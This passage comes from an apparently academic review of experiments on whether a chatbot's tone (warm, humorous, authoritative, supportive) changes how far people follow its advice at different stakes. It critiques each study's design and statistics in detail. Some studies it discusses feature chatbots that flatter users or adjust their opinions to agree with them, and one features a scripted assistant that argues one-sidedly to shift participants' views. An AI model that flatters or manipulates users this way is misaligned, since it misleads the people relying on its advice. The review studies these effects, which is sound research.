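Participants always read the neutral text first. They had already read the same content and rated each item twice before they saw an expressive version, so many may have just repeated their answers. This would make a favourable tone look less effective than it is. The sudden change in tone could also have drawn attention to the jokes and made them more irritating. The group that read the neutral text twice shows the effect of repetition, but not of that change. Okoso and colleagues chose this order to give everyone the same baseline and to collect comments during the study. Giving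 each person only one version would have been closer to how people use chatbots.

Another problem with the reoffending task is that its measure ignores the direction of a change. Suppose the AI gives a defendant a score of 3 and a participant has settled on 5. If a humorous text then moves the participant to 4, closer to the AI's score, or to 6, further from it, the measure records a change of one point either way. A tone that persuades everyone and a tone that repels everyone could therefore get the same result. Random changes of mind also count in full, whereas they would tend to cancel out if the measure recorded direction. A better measure would have been how far each rating moved towards the AI's score.

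The researchers did not measure how carefully people thought or compare strong reasons with weak ones. In the reoffending task, they used only defendants for whom GPT-4o's risk category matched the one from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool. Without deliberately bad advice, they could not tell whether a tone acted as a cue or got people to read the reasons more closely.

### One journey at two levels of urgency

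Keeping the topic the same avoids some of these problems. In *Does Tone Matter?*, Vredenborg, Bentvelzen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to imagine a public transport journey that had gone wrong and an app that recommended another route. Everyone considered two versions of the journey, one urgent, with possible bad consequences, and one with plenty of time and little to lose. Each person saw the app's explanation in only one tone, either neutral, authoritative, humorous or empathic. The facts were the same in all four, and the researchers had first checked with 32 other people that readers could recognise each tone.

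Participants rated the explanation on six qualities, including trustworthiness and persuasiveness. The table shows average satisfaction on a seven-point scale, with the effect of each tone in brackets. The figure for the authoritative tone at low urgency was calculated from the published averages.

| Tone | Low urgency | High urgency | T(low) − T(high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.41 | 5.10 | – |
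| Empathic | 5.57 (+0.16) | 5.05 (−0.05) | 0.21 |
| Humorous | 4.49 (−0.92) | 4.00 (−1.10) | 0.18 |
| Authoritative | 5.29 (−0.12) | 5.27 (+0.17) | −0.29 |

The effects of tone differed only slightly with urgency, and the interaction across the six qualities was not significant (F = 0.80, p = 0.696). The empathic tone fit the prediction, with a slight benefit when little was at stake and none when more was at stake. The authoritative tone showed the opposite pattern, which might be expected if people in a hurry take confidence as a sign that the app is reliable.

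Vredenborg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effects of tone vary with the situation, noting that urgency significantly lowered several ratings of the humorous and empathic explanations but not of the neutral and authoritative ones. This does not establish an interaction. Satisfaction fell by 0.52 points with the empathic tone and by 0.31 with the neutral one, and chance could easily explain the gap. They acknowledge that their sample could detect only medium-sized interactions, so a small one may exist.

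Urgency is also an awkward substitute for stakes. A traveller about to miss a flight has good reason to think carefully about the route but little time to do so. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the higher stakes should weaken the effect of tone and the time pressure should strengthen it, so the two could cancel out. Participants also only imagined the journey, and they rated the explanation without choosing a route.

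Humour did badly in both this experiment and the one on public issues. People trusted the humorous explanation less than the authoritative one and were less satisfied with it than with any other, even when they weren't in a hurry. Averaging humour with warmth or authority into a single "expressive" condition may therefore show no effect, because the clear harm from humour can cancel out the slight benefits of other tones.

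### Persuasive explanations and reliance on AI

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more persuasive style makes people follow an AI's predictions more often. The 320 participants judged either whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than $108,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, they saw a description of the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, made their own choice, and then learned whether they were right.

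A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which had been prompted to write it in no particular style, in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The researchers expected people to follow the AI more as the style became more persuasive, and to make less accurate decisions as a result.

Explanations affected reliance, meaning how often people chose the same answer as the AI (F = 3.15, p = 0.03). But only the neutral explanation raised it significantly compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive style came close to significance (p just under 0.09), and reliance seemed to decline with the propaganda style. The accuracy of people's decisions did not change significantly (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). Further analysis suggested that greater reliance didn't improve accuracy because much of the increase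 came in cases where the AI was wrong.

People who saw the propaganda version also took longer to decide after the text finished appearing. They may have been thinking harder about the reasons, or trying to find them among the rhetoric. In one case, the AI predicted a high income for a 28-year-old manager and described her "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Like the film task, this experiment gives little support to the idea that forceful wording acts as a favourable cue when people have little at stake. Participants received a fixed payment and the cases concerned strangers, yet the plainest explanation increased reliance at least as much as the more persuasive ones. Feedback after every case may have limited the influence of style, because people could learn how often the AI was right without judging it by its wording.

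Marusich and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so they could not test the interaction between tone and stakes. They also did not keep the reasons the same across tones. Prompting for logical fallacies means requesting bad arguments as well as a different tone. If the wording attracted some readers while the reasoning put others off, the overall effect could be close to zero. They could have separated the effects of tone and reasoning by requesting the neutral explanation's reasons in a more forceful style.

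## Supportive and precise advice at high and low risk

In the transport experiment, urgency was a poor substitute for stakes because it also implied less time to think. En-Hsien Su varied risk instead in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (2026), a student thesis at the University of Washington. In Su's experiment, 227 US adults read a chatbot's advice to a fictional woman called Anna. Su randomly assigned them to eight groups of about 28 people, which differed in style (supportive or precise), risk (high or low) and topic (account security or mask wearing).

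### Why risk might make style matter more

Su expected a chatbot's style to affect trust more when the risk is high, and therefore to have more influence on whether people follow its advice. This is the opposite of what the elaboration likelihood model predicts, and would make T(low) − T(high) negative. When a decision feels risky and people can't fully check the advice, they have to decide whether to trust the adviser. A chatbot has no reputation or shared history with the user, so its style is one of the few signs available. Precise wording suggests competence, and supportive wording suggests that the chatbot is on the user's side. Risk also makes people anxious, so they may welcome reassurance more.

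Su cites Petty and Cacioppo for the idea that people rely more on mental shortcuts when risk is low, but concludes that people will then notice the style of advice without letting it affect their decisions much. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a cue like style should have the most influence when risk is low.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, worried people examine the advice if they are able to, whereas in Su's account they examine the adviser. Most people can tell that changing a leaked password is sensible, so they have little need to judge whether the chatbot is trustworthy. Su's reasoning seems better suited to a patient who has to choose between two drugs and cannot interpret the trial results. The topics in the thesis therefore gave the elaboration likelihood model a fairly good chance of being right.

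### Advice for Anna

The description of Anna changed with the level of risk:

| Topic | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Account security | She is a college senior. Google tells her that data breaches are increasing and encourages her to add security steps. | She is in her 60s. Someone has tried to get into her accounts, her login details have leaked, and she must reset her password immediately. |
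| Mask wearing | She is a college senior in her 20s. An outbreak seems to be fading, and few people on her bus wear masks. | She is a retiree in her 70s. She has heard that another outbreak is coming, and more people on her bus are wearing masks. |

In the precise version, the chatbot answered with a short list of instructions, such as "Report any suspicious activity." In the supportive version, it first acknowledged that Anna might feel uneasy and asked what worried her most. It then gave much the same steps in longer sentences and offered more help.

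Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were Anna. Su calls this adherence. They also rated two kinds of trust. Competence-based trust is confidence that the chatbot is capable and reliable. Feeling-based trust is a sense that it cares. Participants expressed this second kind by agreeing, for example, that the chatbot would make them feel emotionally supported.

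Supportive advice raised feeling-based trust by 0.36 points on average compared with precise advice (p = 0.044). It lowered competence-based trust by 0.26 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Risk did not significantly change the effect of style on feeling-based trust (p = 0.170) or competence-based trust (p = 0.138), so the trust results do not clearly support either prediction.

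Su also estimated how much style affected adherence through each kind of trust. Each estimate multiplies how much the supportive style changed trust by how much adherence changed with each point of trust. The table shows both numbers, with the changes in trust calculated from the other published figures.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change in competence-based trust with supportive style | −0.47 | −0.06 |
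| Adherence per point of competence-based trust | 0.455 | 0.734 |
| **Effect on adherence through competence-based trust** | −0.215 | −0.042 |
| Change in feeling-based trust with supportive style | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Adherence per point of feeling-based trust | 0.287 | −0.062 |
| **Effect on adherence through feeling-based trust** | 0.035 | −0.036 |

Only one of the four effects on adherence is statistically significant (−0.215, or about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale). It occurs at low risk, where the supportive chatbot seemed less competent, and people who thought it less competent were less willing to follow its advice. The effect looks smaller at high risk, but chance could explain the difference between the two levels (0.174, 95% confidence interval −0.204 to 0.564).

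If that difference is real, the supportive tone may have acted as an unfavourable cue, with its strongest negative effect when people cared least. The prediction about AI advice requires the tone to act as a favourable cue.

The estimates for feeling-based trust may also explain why supportive wording did not make people more willing to follow the advice. The wording seems to have raised this trust mainly at high risk, where the trust made no detectable difference to that willingness. At low risk, people with more of this trust were more willing to follow the advice, but supportive wording barely raised it.

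Su does not report whether people who read supportive advice were more willing to follow it than people who read precise advice, which would be the most direct comparison. The two routes in the table add up to about −0.18 points at low risk and −0.08 at high risk. These totals leave out any effect of style that does not pass through trust, such as a friendly greeting that makes someone more inclined to agree without changing what they think of the chatbot.

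### Feeling cared for and following advice

The risk levels differed most clearly in how feeling-based trust related to adherence. At low risk, each extra point of feeling-based trust was associated with 0.287 points more adherence. At high risk, the slope was −0.062, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two slopes was significant (p = 0.011). Competence-based trust predicted adherence at both risk levels.

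This fits the elaboration likelihood model. Whether a chatbot seems caring doesn't affect whether two-step verification will protect an account, so someone thinking carefully should disregard how caring it seems. The chatbot's competence is more relevant. Ratings of competence may also partly reflect the advice itself, since someone who finds the steps sensible will probably think the chatbot capable. In the exam study, strong arguments similarly made the supposed author seem more qualified.

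However, the result is a correlation, because Su randomly assigned the style of the advice but not how much people trusted the chatbot. People who already like chatbots may feel supported by them and also follow their advice, whatever the tone. Others may have decided to follow the advice because it was sensible, and then given the chatbot generous ratings.

Competence-based trust still predicted adherence at high risk, so people's answers must have varied enough for something to predict them. Feeling-based trust therefore didn't stop predicting adherence simply because everyone would reset a leaked password. It remains possible that people who like chatbots behave differently from others only when little is at stake.

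To show an effect of tone, a study would have to find that supportive wording raises feeling-based trust and, through it, adherence. Su tested this and found no significant effect at either level of risk. The correlation is therefore no reason for a company to expect that a warmer chatbot would get more people to follow its low-risk advice.

### Problems with the two styles

Participants rated the supportive advice only slightly more supportive than the precise advice (5.69 versus 5.36 out of 7), and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.054). Even a bare list of instructions apparently seemed quite supportive. Su suggests that the supportive version still contained clear steps and the precise one was still polite, and recommends that future studies vary supportiveness and precision separately.

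The experiment also had no neutral version, so it cannot show whether supportive wording did harm or precise wording did good. The precise list is close to neutral wording, but Su expected its style to build trust too. If it did, supportive advice would look less effective beside it than beside an ordinary reply.

The supportive reply about account security is about 225 words long, and the precise one is 47. Much of the extra length comes from questions. The chatbot asks to hear more before sharing its view, then gives its advice before Anna can answer. Some readers may have found this odd and rated the chatbot as less competent because of it.

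The supportive replies also contain different information. In the mask scenario, the supportive chatbot explains that keeping a distance lowers the chance of contact with someone who is sick, while the precise one gives the instruction without a reason. The supportive chatbot is also less firm, offering general steps for people in a similar situation, while the precise one tells Anna to take them. Any of these changes could explain a difference in adherence.

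### Problems with the two levels of risk

Anna's age and circumstances changed along with her risk. A participant may find it easier to imagine being a student than a retiree, or may think an older person needs more patient help with a security alert. In the mask scenario, more of the other bus passengers wore masks when the risk was high, so participants may have been responding to what others were doing.

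The advice was the same at high and low risk, so it suited some situations better than others. Six months of precautions makes sense for a woman in her 70s if another outbreak is coming, but a student in her 20s whose city is recovering from one may find that excessive. If participants also found it excessive, their reaction to the chatbot at low risk would partly reflect a poor recommendation.

The two risk levels were also fairly close together, much closer than a mortgage and a rucksack would be. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the risk at 6.44 on average in the high-risk versions and 5.19 in the low-risk ones, so they saw even Anna's low-risk situation as moderately risky.

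More importantly, only Anna faced any risk. Participants earned $1 for about five minutes' work, and their own accounts and health were not at stake. Like the people who rated defendants, they may have recognised the risk without caring more about the advice. Su also didn't compare good advice with bad to check how closely participants examined it.

Giving participants something of their own to lose would help, but it might not be enough. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from images of virtual creatures, with recommendations from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some stood to lose a £4.50 bonus for poor accuracy and read that the disease was life-threatening. The others stood to lose £1.50 and read that it was mild.

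The group with more at stake spent longer on each decision but followed the AI's wrong diagnoses more often. Johnson suggests that people may have found the images too complex to be sure of their own judgement and deferred to the AI under pressure. The AI gave a diagnosis without reasons, so they had no argument to weigh. The experiment did not vary tone, but it illustrates why time spent on a decision is a poor measure of elaboration.

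### What 227 people can detect

Even with better materials, the experiment would probably have been too small to detect the predicted interaction. Suppose supportive wording raises adherence by 0.3 standard deviations at low risk, which is about 0.4 points on Su's scale, and has no effect at high risk. The difference between the two effects, T(low) − T(high), is then 0.3 standard deviations.

Combining the two topics leaves four groups, one for each pairing of style and risk. The standard error of the estimated interaction, in standard deviations, is:

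4 / √N = 4 / √227 ≈ 0.27

The true interaction of 0.3 is only about 1.1 times this standard error. To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.52, so an experiment of this size would miss the interaction about 80% of the time.

For an 80% chance of detecting it, the interaction would have to be 2.8 times the standard error:

0.3 = 2.8 × 4 / √N, so N ≈ 1,400

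That is about six times the number of people who took part. With 227 participants, the interaction would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Few effects of wording are likely to be that large, and a difference between two such effects is even less likely to be.

The results on trust are just as imprecise. The published F values (1.89 for feeling-based trust and 2.22 for competence-based trust) imply interactions of around 0.4 standard deviations, each with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.9, so either effect could be substantial or absent. The supportive style's advantage in feeling-based trust was larger at high risk, as Su predicted, while the precise style's advantage in competence-based trust was larger at low risk.

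### Other experiments on tone and stakes

A few other experiments have examined both a chatbot's style and the importance of a decision, but none settles the question. Santos's (2022) master's dissertation, *The impact of analytical and intuitive appeals*, drew on the elaboration likelihood model to study shopping recommendations from a chatbot that described product features either intuitively or analytically. The type of description had no significant overall effect on persuasion, and neither involvement nor the type of product changed its effect. There was some sign that people who tend to rely on intuition found the intuitive version more persuasive. This is only a rough test of expressive wording, because describing a feature differently can change the reasons as well as the tone.

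An experiment in China found a pattern closer to the prediction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people chat with a bot about stress for twenty turns. The bot was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma that involved either lesser harm or life and death, and the bot recommended what to do.

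In the less severe dilemmas, people tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal bot had more capacity for moral judgement and feeling, particularly if it recommended accepting some harm to prevent greater harm. Style alone had little effect on either impression. Warmth therefore seems to have helped more when the stakes were lower, as the argument from the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

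Zhang's explanation is that a chatbot's style has to suit the seriousness of the situation. On this view, warmth loses its appeal in a grave dilemma because it seems out of place, even if people are thinking no harder. An efficient tone should gain influence as the stakes rise. If tone is only a peripheral cue, both styles should instead lose influence. The ratings of the formal bot fit Zhang's account somewhat better, but they reflect opinions of the bot, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone followed its recommendation. The harm would also have fallen on the people in the dilemma, not on the participants.

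In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot conversations about health problems ranging from heartburn to chest pain, with some replies worded confidently and others tentatively. Tone made little difference to people's reactions, and they generally thought even the tentative replies sounded confident. Inaccurate advice, by contrast, lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale.

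Each health problem had only three conversations, which differed in accuracy and in whether they carried a disclaimer as well as in tone. This makes it impossible to isolate the effect of a confident tone in advice about chest pain and compare it with the effect in advice about heartburn. Everyone saw the conversations in the same order, so people may also have become more critical as they went along.

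Financial decisions allow a sharper contrast in stakes. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to each rate advice on four of eight financial decisions, which included travel insurance, credit card debt and long-term investing. Half of the eight had larger or longer-lasting consequences. The advice came in the neutral voice of an AI assistant, the measured voice of a financial planner or the chatty voice of an online forum, but the facts and recommendation for each decision stayed the same.

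The planner's style raised people's willingness to follow the advice by about 0.17 standard deviations compared with the neutral style. The forum style, the most expressive of the three, made almost no difference. High stakes lowered willingness by about 0.16 standard deviations, perhaps because people worried more that the advice could harm them. The planner's advice also included trade-offs and long-term consequences, so some of its advantage may have come from better reasons.

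Kapadia and colleagues found no robust evidence that stakes changed how people's opinions of the advice and its source affected their trust or willingness to follow it. Su found such a change for the feeling of being cared for, which the financial experiment did not measure. The main analysis of the financial advice estimates the effects of style and stakes separately, so the 0.17 is an average over large and small decisions. Estimating the planner's advantage separately for large and small decisions would test whether the effect of style depends on the stakes. With 1,140 ratings, that estimate should be more precise than one from 227 people who each gave a single answer.

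## Warm chatbots in tasks with little at stake

An experiment can test part of the prediction without varying the stakes. If warmth works as a favourable peripheral cue, it should make advice more persuasive when people have almost nothing to lose. In one 2026 experiment, people decided on a flood budget for a fictional city, and warmth made a chatbot less persuasive. In another from the same year, people answered factual questions for 10p each, and warmth made them agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers.

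### The flood budget

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that the city of Harborview faced worsening floods. In the scenario, experts had assessed a proposed barrier system called StormShield and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 questions and reported their decision and confidence again.

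The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers wrote its counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for every participant. The assistant didn't recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget.

Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's warmth and its use of personal references. The warm version praised each question ("Great question") and added emojis, and the neutral version did neither. Half of the assistants also told participants that they would explain the matter in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. This gave four groups of about 100 people.

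| Assistant | Confidence in experts, before → after | Average fall | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66.5 → 55.0 | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, personal references | 67.3 → 62.9 | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm | 66.6 → 62.6 | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, personal references | 68.7 → 60.5 | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. After adjustment for participants' personality, AI literacy and chatbot use, the fall was 7.7 points smaller with the warm assistant (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3, p = 0.022). In a model that also held trust in the assistant constant, the difference was 7.2 points (p = 0.031). Personal references alone reduced the fall by about as much as warmth did. With both features, the fall was only 3.6 points smaller than with the plain assistant, a difference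 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285).

The effect of warmth depended on whether the assistant also made personal references (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Warmth made the assistant less persuasive when it made no personal references. When it did make them, the warm assistant was 4.0 points more persuasive, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.235). Averaged over both cases, warmth made no detectable difference (p = 0.431).

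A difference of 7.7 points is about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth only if the effect was about 9.5 points or more. Significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate effects, so the true figure is probably smaller than 7.7.

### Changed confidence and changed decisions

Warmth had no detectable effect on what people decided (p = 0.906). In each group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. In the warm group without personal references, confidence in the experts fell by only 4 points on average, yet 42 of the 73 people who had approved the budget changed their minds.

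The difference between the two questions may explain part of this gap. One asked about confidence in the experts' evaluation, and the other asked about approving their budget "as is". Someone can still think the experts are competent but conclude that the money would do more good in schools.

The assistant probably caused much of the switching, since only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget moved the other way. But no group answered twice without talking to an assistant, so some people may have reconsidered because the researchers asked them again, or because every answer they read ended with encouragement to do so.

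A yes-or-no decision can also miss small effects. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a change of a few points in confidence may be too small to flip it. If warmth had weakened people's inclination to reject the budget by as many standard deviations as it weakened the shift in confidence, the share of approvers who switched would have dropped from 60% to about 48%. With around 70 approvers in each group, the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a drop of that size. The results therefore don't establish that warmth changes confidence without affecting decisions.

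Research on political persuasion gives another reason not to infer warmth's effect on what people do from its effect on their confidence, or the reverse. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI changed people's attitudes and got them to act, for example by signing real petitions, but the two effects were uncorrelated. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue produced relatively larger effects on attitudes but not on actions. The two effects can still occur together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to donations of real money.

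Participants' own characteristics predicted their decisions better than the assistant's style did. People who said they were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation (p = 0.008), and more agreeable people were less likely to reject it (p = 0.032).

### Why might warmth have backfired?

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the results on confidence, which can be partly checked against their own data. One explanation is that the neutral assistant seemed cold but competent. They draw on *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022), in which 92 people read a review of a shower foam, supposedly by members of a particular group. People liked the foam more when the reviewers were lawyers or career women, whom they saw as competent but cold, than when the reviewers were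 housewives or disabled people, whom they saw as warm but less competent.

In a second experiment, Linne and colleagues first asked 203 people to imagine crossing a rope course, either taking great care not to touch the ropes or holding hands with their teammates. The competent groups were more persuasive after the accuracy exercise and the warm groups after the togetherness exercise, though this interaction was only just significant (p = 0.046).

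A flood budget calls for accuracy, so an assistant that sounded competent might well have had an advantage. But in the first shower foam experiment, students did about as well as the lawyers and career women, although participants saw the students as much warmer. Warmth did no harm there when it came with competence, so this explanation works only if praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent.

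*Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which emoticons made customer service employees seem warmer but less competent. The flood study didn't measure how capable the assistant seemed, so it can't confirm that the same thing happened there. Its "competent trust" scale covered honesty, lack of bias and integrity. Scores were slightly higher for the plain neutral assistant than for the warm one (5.09 against 4.87 out of 7), but the four groups did not differ significantly, and differences in trust accounted for almost none of the effect of warmth.

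Yazan and colleagues also suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they did not ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative. Neither this explanation nor the one about competence accounts well for the fourth group, whose assistant combined praise, emojis and personal references. That assistant should have seemed the least competent of the four, or the most eager to persuade, yet it did nearly as well as the plain one.

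Another possibility is that irrelevant material diluted the arguments. An analogy between flood barriers and a participant's hobby is irrelevant to whether the budget is too large, and people tend to give relevant information less weight when it is mixed with irrelevant details. Personal references added about 21 words to answers of about 98 words. But the warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones, so added length can't explain why warmth backfired. It can't fully explain the effect of personal references either, because they added just as many words to the warm answers without doing harm.

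But the warm answers were also easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.263). Making the answers warm made them more readable, so the adjustment can't separate the two effects. Within each group, people who got more readable answers were no less persuaded, which is some evidence against readability as the cause.

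Under the elaboration likelihood model, readability might still matter. The assistant's counterarguments were opinions without supporting facts. If easier wording helped people notice how weak they were, a warm assistant would persuade less because its readers thought more. To test this, the researchers would have needed both strong and weak counterarguments.

Yazan and colleagues offer the explanation that best accounts for the fourth group. They propose that references to someone's background suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one, which would explain why personal references hurt only the neutral assistant. It is less clear why warmth alone should do harm, unless praise seems empty from an assistant that shows no other interest in the person. The praise may have seemed especially empty in this experiment because the researchers supplied questions for participants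 to ask, so many people were told "Great question" about a question somebody else had written.

Warmth does not always work well with tailoring. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral, and either came to agree with them or kept presenting both sides. The table shows how authentic they found the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

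| | Agreed with the participant | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the participant | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that both praised people and agreed with them seemed the least authentic (p = 0.033 for the interaction), and one participant compared it to a "yes man". This is nearly the opposite of the flood study, where warmth and tailoring worked better together than apart. The difference may be due to the kind of tailoring, since Sun and Wang's chatbot adapted its opinions to the user, while the flood assistant adapted only its analogies and kept arguing for the same position. Praise may seem more like flattery when the chatbot has just changed its opinion to match the user's.

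None of these explanations accounts for all four groups, and Yazan and colleagues describe several of the explanations as untested. The pattern may also be partly due to chance, since the interaction comes from a single experiment and its confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 21.1 points. Repeating the experiment with the same four groups would be more useful now than proposing another explanation.

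### Six factual questions

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones. When the question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, some people saw "bottlenose dolphins", which is correct, and others saw "Asian elephants".

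Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest saw the same answers in a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The paper describes the 10p in one place as payment for each question answered and in another as a reward for accuracy, but either way a wrong answer cost at most 10p.

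Warmth had no significant effect on whether people asked the chatbot anything (p = 0.388), consulted another AI source (p = 0.751) or visited other websites (p = 0.502). It also made no significant difference to how many questions they got right (p = 0.225). But when the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were more likely to choose its answer (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the wrong answer it gave, which raised the probability for an average participant from about 35% to about 53%, although the data are compatible with a probability between 37% and 68% for the warm version.

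People can agree more with wrong answers without getting many more questions wrong. Each question had two other incorrect options, and some of the people who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen one of them. Accuracy on these questions was somewhat lower with the warm chatbot, but the estimate is too imprecise to be informative (p = 0.347).

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth had almost the same estimated effect on agreement with the chatbot when its answers were correct (0.66 on the model's log-odds scale, p = 0.057) as when they were wrong (0.72). This suggests that warmth may increase agreement whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues instead conclude that warmth matters when the chatbot is wrong, because conflicting sources leave people uncertain and a friendly tone then makes them more likely to side with the chatbot, but their figures don't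 support singling out wrong answers.

We would expect a peripheral cue to have this kind of effect. If the tone had made people examine the answers more closely, it should have made correct answers more persuasive and wrong ones less so. The fact-question study is therefore one of the few experiments on AI advice in which warmth worked roughly as the argument from the elaboration likelihood model requires.

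The evidence is still weak. The effect of warmth on agreement was not significant across right and wrong answers combined (p = 0.077). The researchers estimated the effect of warmth in nine statistical models, and only the one for agreement with wrong answers gave a significant result. The models also controlled for several ratings participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If the warm style changed those ratings, controlling for them could make its effect on agreement look larger or smaller than it was.

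People could still care about a 10p question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did, though the stakes were the same for both groups. To find out whether warmth sways people who are making little effort, the researchers could compare its effect in these two groups. The elaboration likelihood model predicts a larger effect among the people who never checked.

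### Why the two results differ

Both experiments conveyed warmth in similar ways, with set phrases of praise and emojis, and participants noticed the added warmth about equally. Average warmth ratings rose from 4.2 to 5.4 out of 7 in the flood study, excluding the groups with personal references, and from 4.8 to 5.7 in the fact-question study. The fact-question chatbot's closing offer of more help may have seemed more considerate than an emoji, but a difference that small is unlikely to turn a harmful effect into a helpful one.

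Yazan and colleagues argue that warmth helps mainly when people are unsure, and that uncertainty may have mattered little in the flood study because a wrong decision had no personal consequences. This explanation is hard to accept because participants had never heard of StormShield, could not look it up, and had just read experts and an AI contradicting each other. Having little at stake would not have made them sure of their decision. By contrast, people in the fact-question study could search for the answer, and their average confidence was between 7 and 8 out of 10 for every question. If warmth helps mainly when people are unsure, it should have helped at least as much with the flood budget as with the fact questions.

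The chatbot's task may matter more. A chatbot that names the first animals to recognise themselves in a mirror appears to have no motive to favour one answer. The flood assistant was making a one-sided case against a panel of experts, so its praise and smiling emojis gave people more reason to wonder about its motives. Flooding is also a more serious subject, and people may find emojis out of place there. An experiment could test both ideas by having the assistant explain the experts' report neutrally to some groups and argue against it to others.

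The studies also measured different outcomes, which may explain most of the apparent conflict. Warmth reduced confidence in the experts in the flood study and had a positive effect on people's choices in the fact-question study. The flood study also recorded choices, and its warm assistant persuaded 3 percentage points fewer approvers than the neutral one, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points fewer to 13 points more. The fact-question study estimated an increase of about 18 points, with an interval from 2 to 33. These ranges overlap, so warmth could have had the same modest positive effect on choices in both experiments.

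### A negative effect when little is at stake

Both experiments used only low-stakes tasks, so they estimate T(low) and give no information about T(high). The fact-question result is therefore compatible with the prediction but doesn't confirm it.

The result on confidence in the flood study is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the prediction requires T(low) to be positive. For warmth without personal references, T(low) was −7.7 points. If warmth had no effect at high stakes, T(low) − T(high) would also be −7.7, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The difference could be positive only if warmth lowered confidence even more when more was at stake, as in invented result D. A company that relied on the argument and gave its chatbot a warm tone for trivial decisions would in this case have made it less persuasive.

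Praise and emojis could have acted as a negative cue, which the elaboration likelihood model allows, and the supportive wording in Su's thesis may have done the same at low risk. But this explanation drops the premise that expressive tone is a favourable cue. Without that premise, the model doesn't imply that warmth will help with small decisions.

Participants may also have cared more than the stakes suggest. Linne and colleagues think that simply being in an experiment may make people want to be accurate. If so, the flood study tested warmth on fairly motivated people and is weaker evidence about someone idly choosing a film. But that wouldn't explain why warmth had a negative effect, since a cue should have little effect on people who are weighing the arguments. In the shower foam experiments, the source of the review mattered even though people clearly distinguished strong claims from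 weak ones, which fits Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model better.

The personal references make the effect of warmth at low stakes even harder to determine. The effect was −7.7 points without them and +4.0 points with them, although the second figure could easily be due to chance. The second figure may be closer to everyday use, because commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can remember details about their users. If mentioning someone's job or hobby can change whether warmth helps or harms, researchers can't treat warmth as a favourable cue in general, even when little is at stake.

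## How far people follow AI on purchases, money, health and politics

The flood and fact-question experiments covered only decisions with little at stake. Other researchers have measured how far people follow AI when they choose books, invest money, deal with health problems or form political opinions. Comparing these areas can suggest whether AI has less influence overall when more is at stake, but it cannot isolate the effect of tone, because advice about a novel and advice about a pension differ in topic, in the reasons given and in what users already know, as well as in wording.

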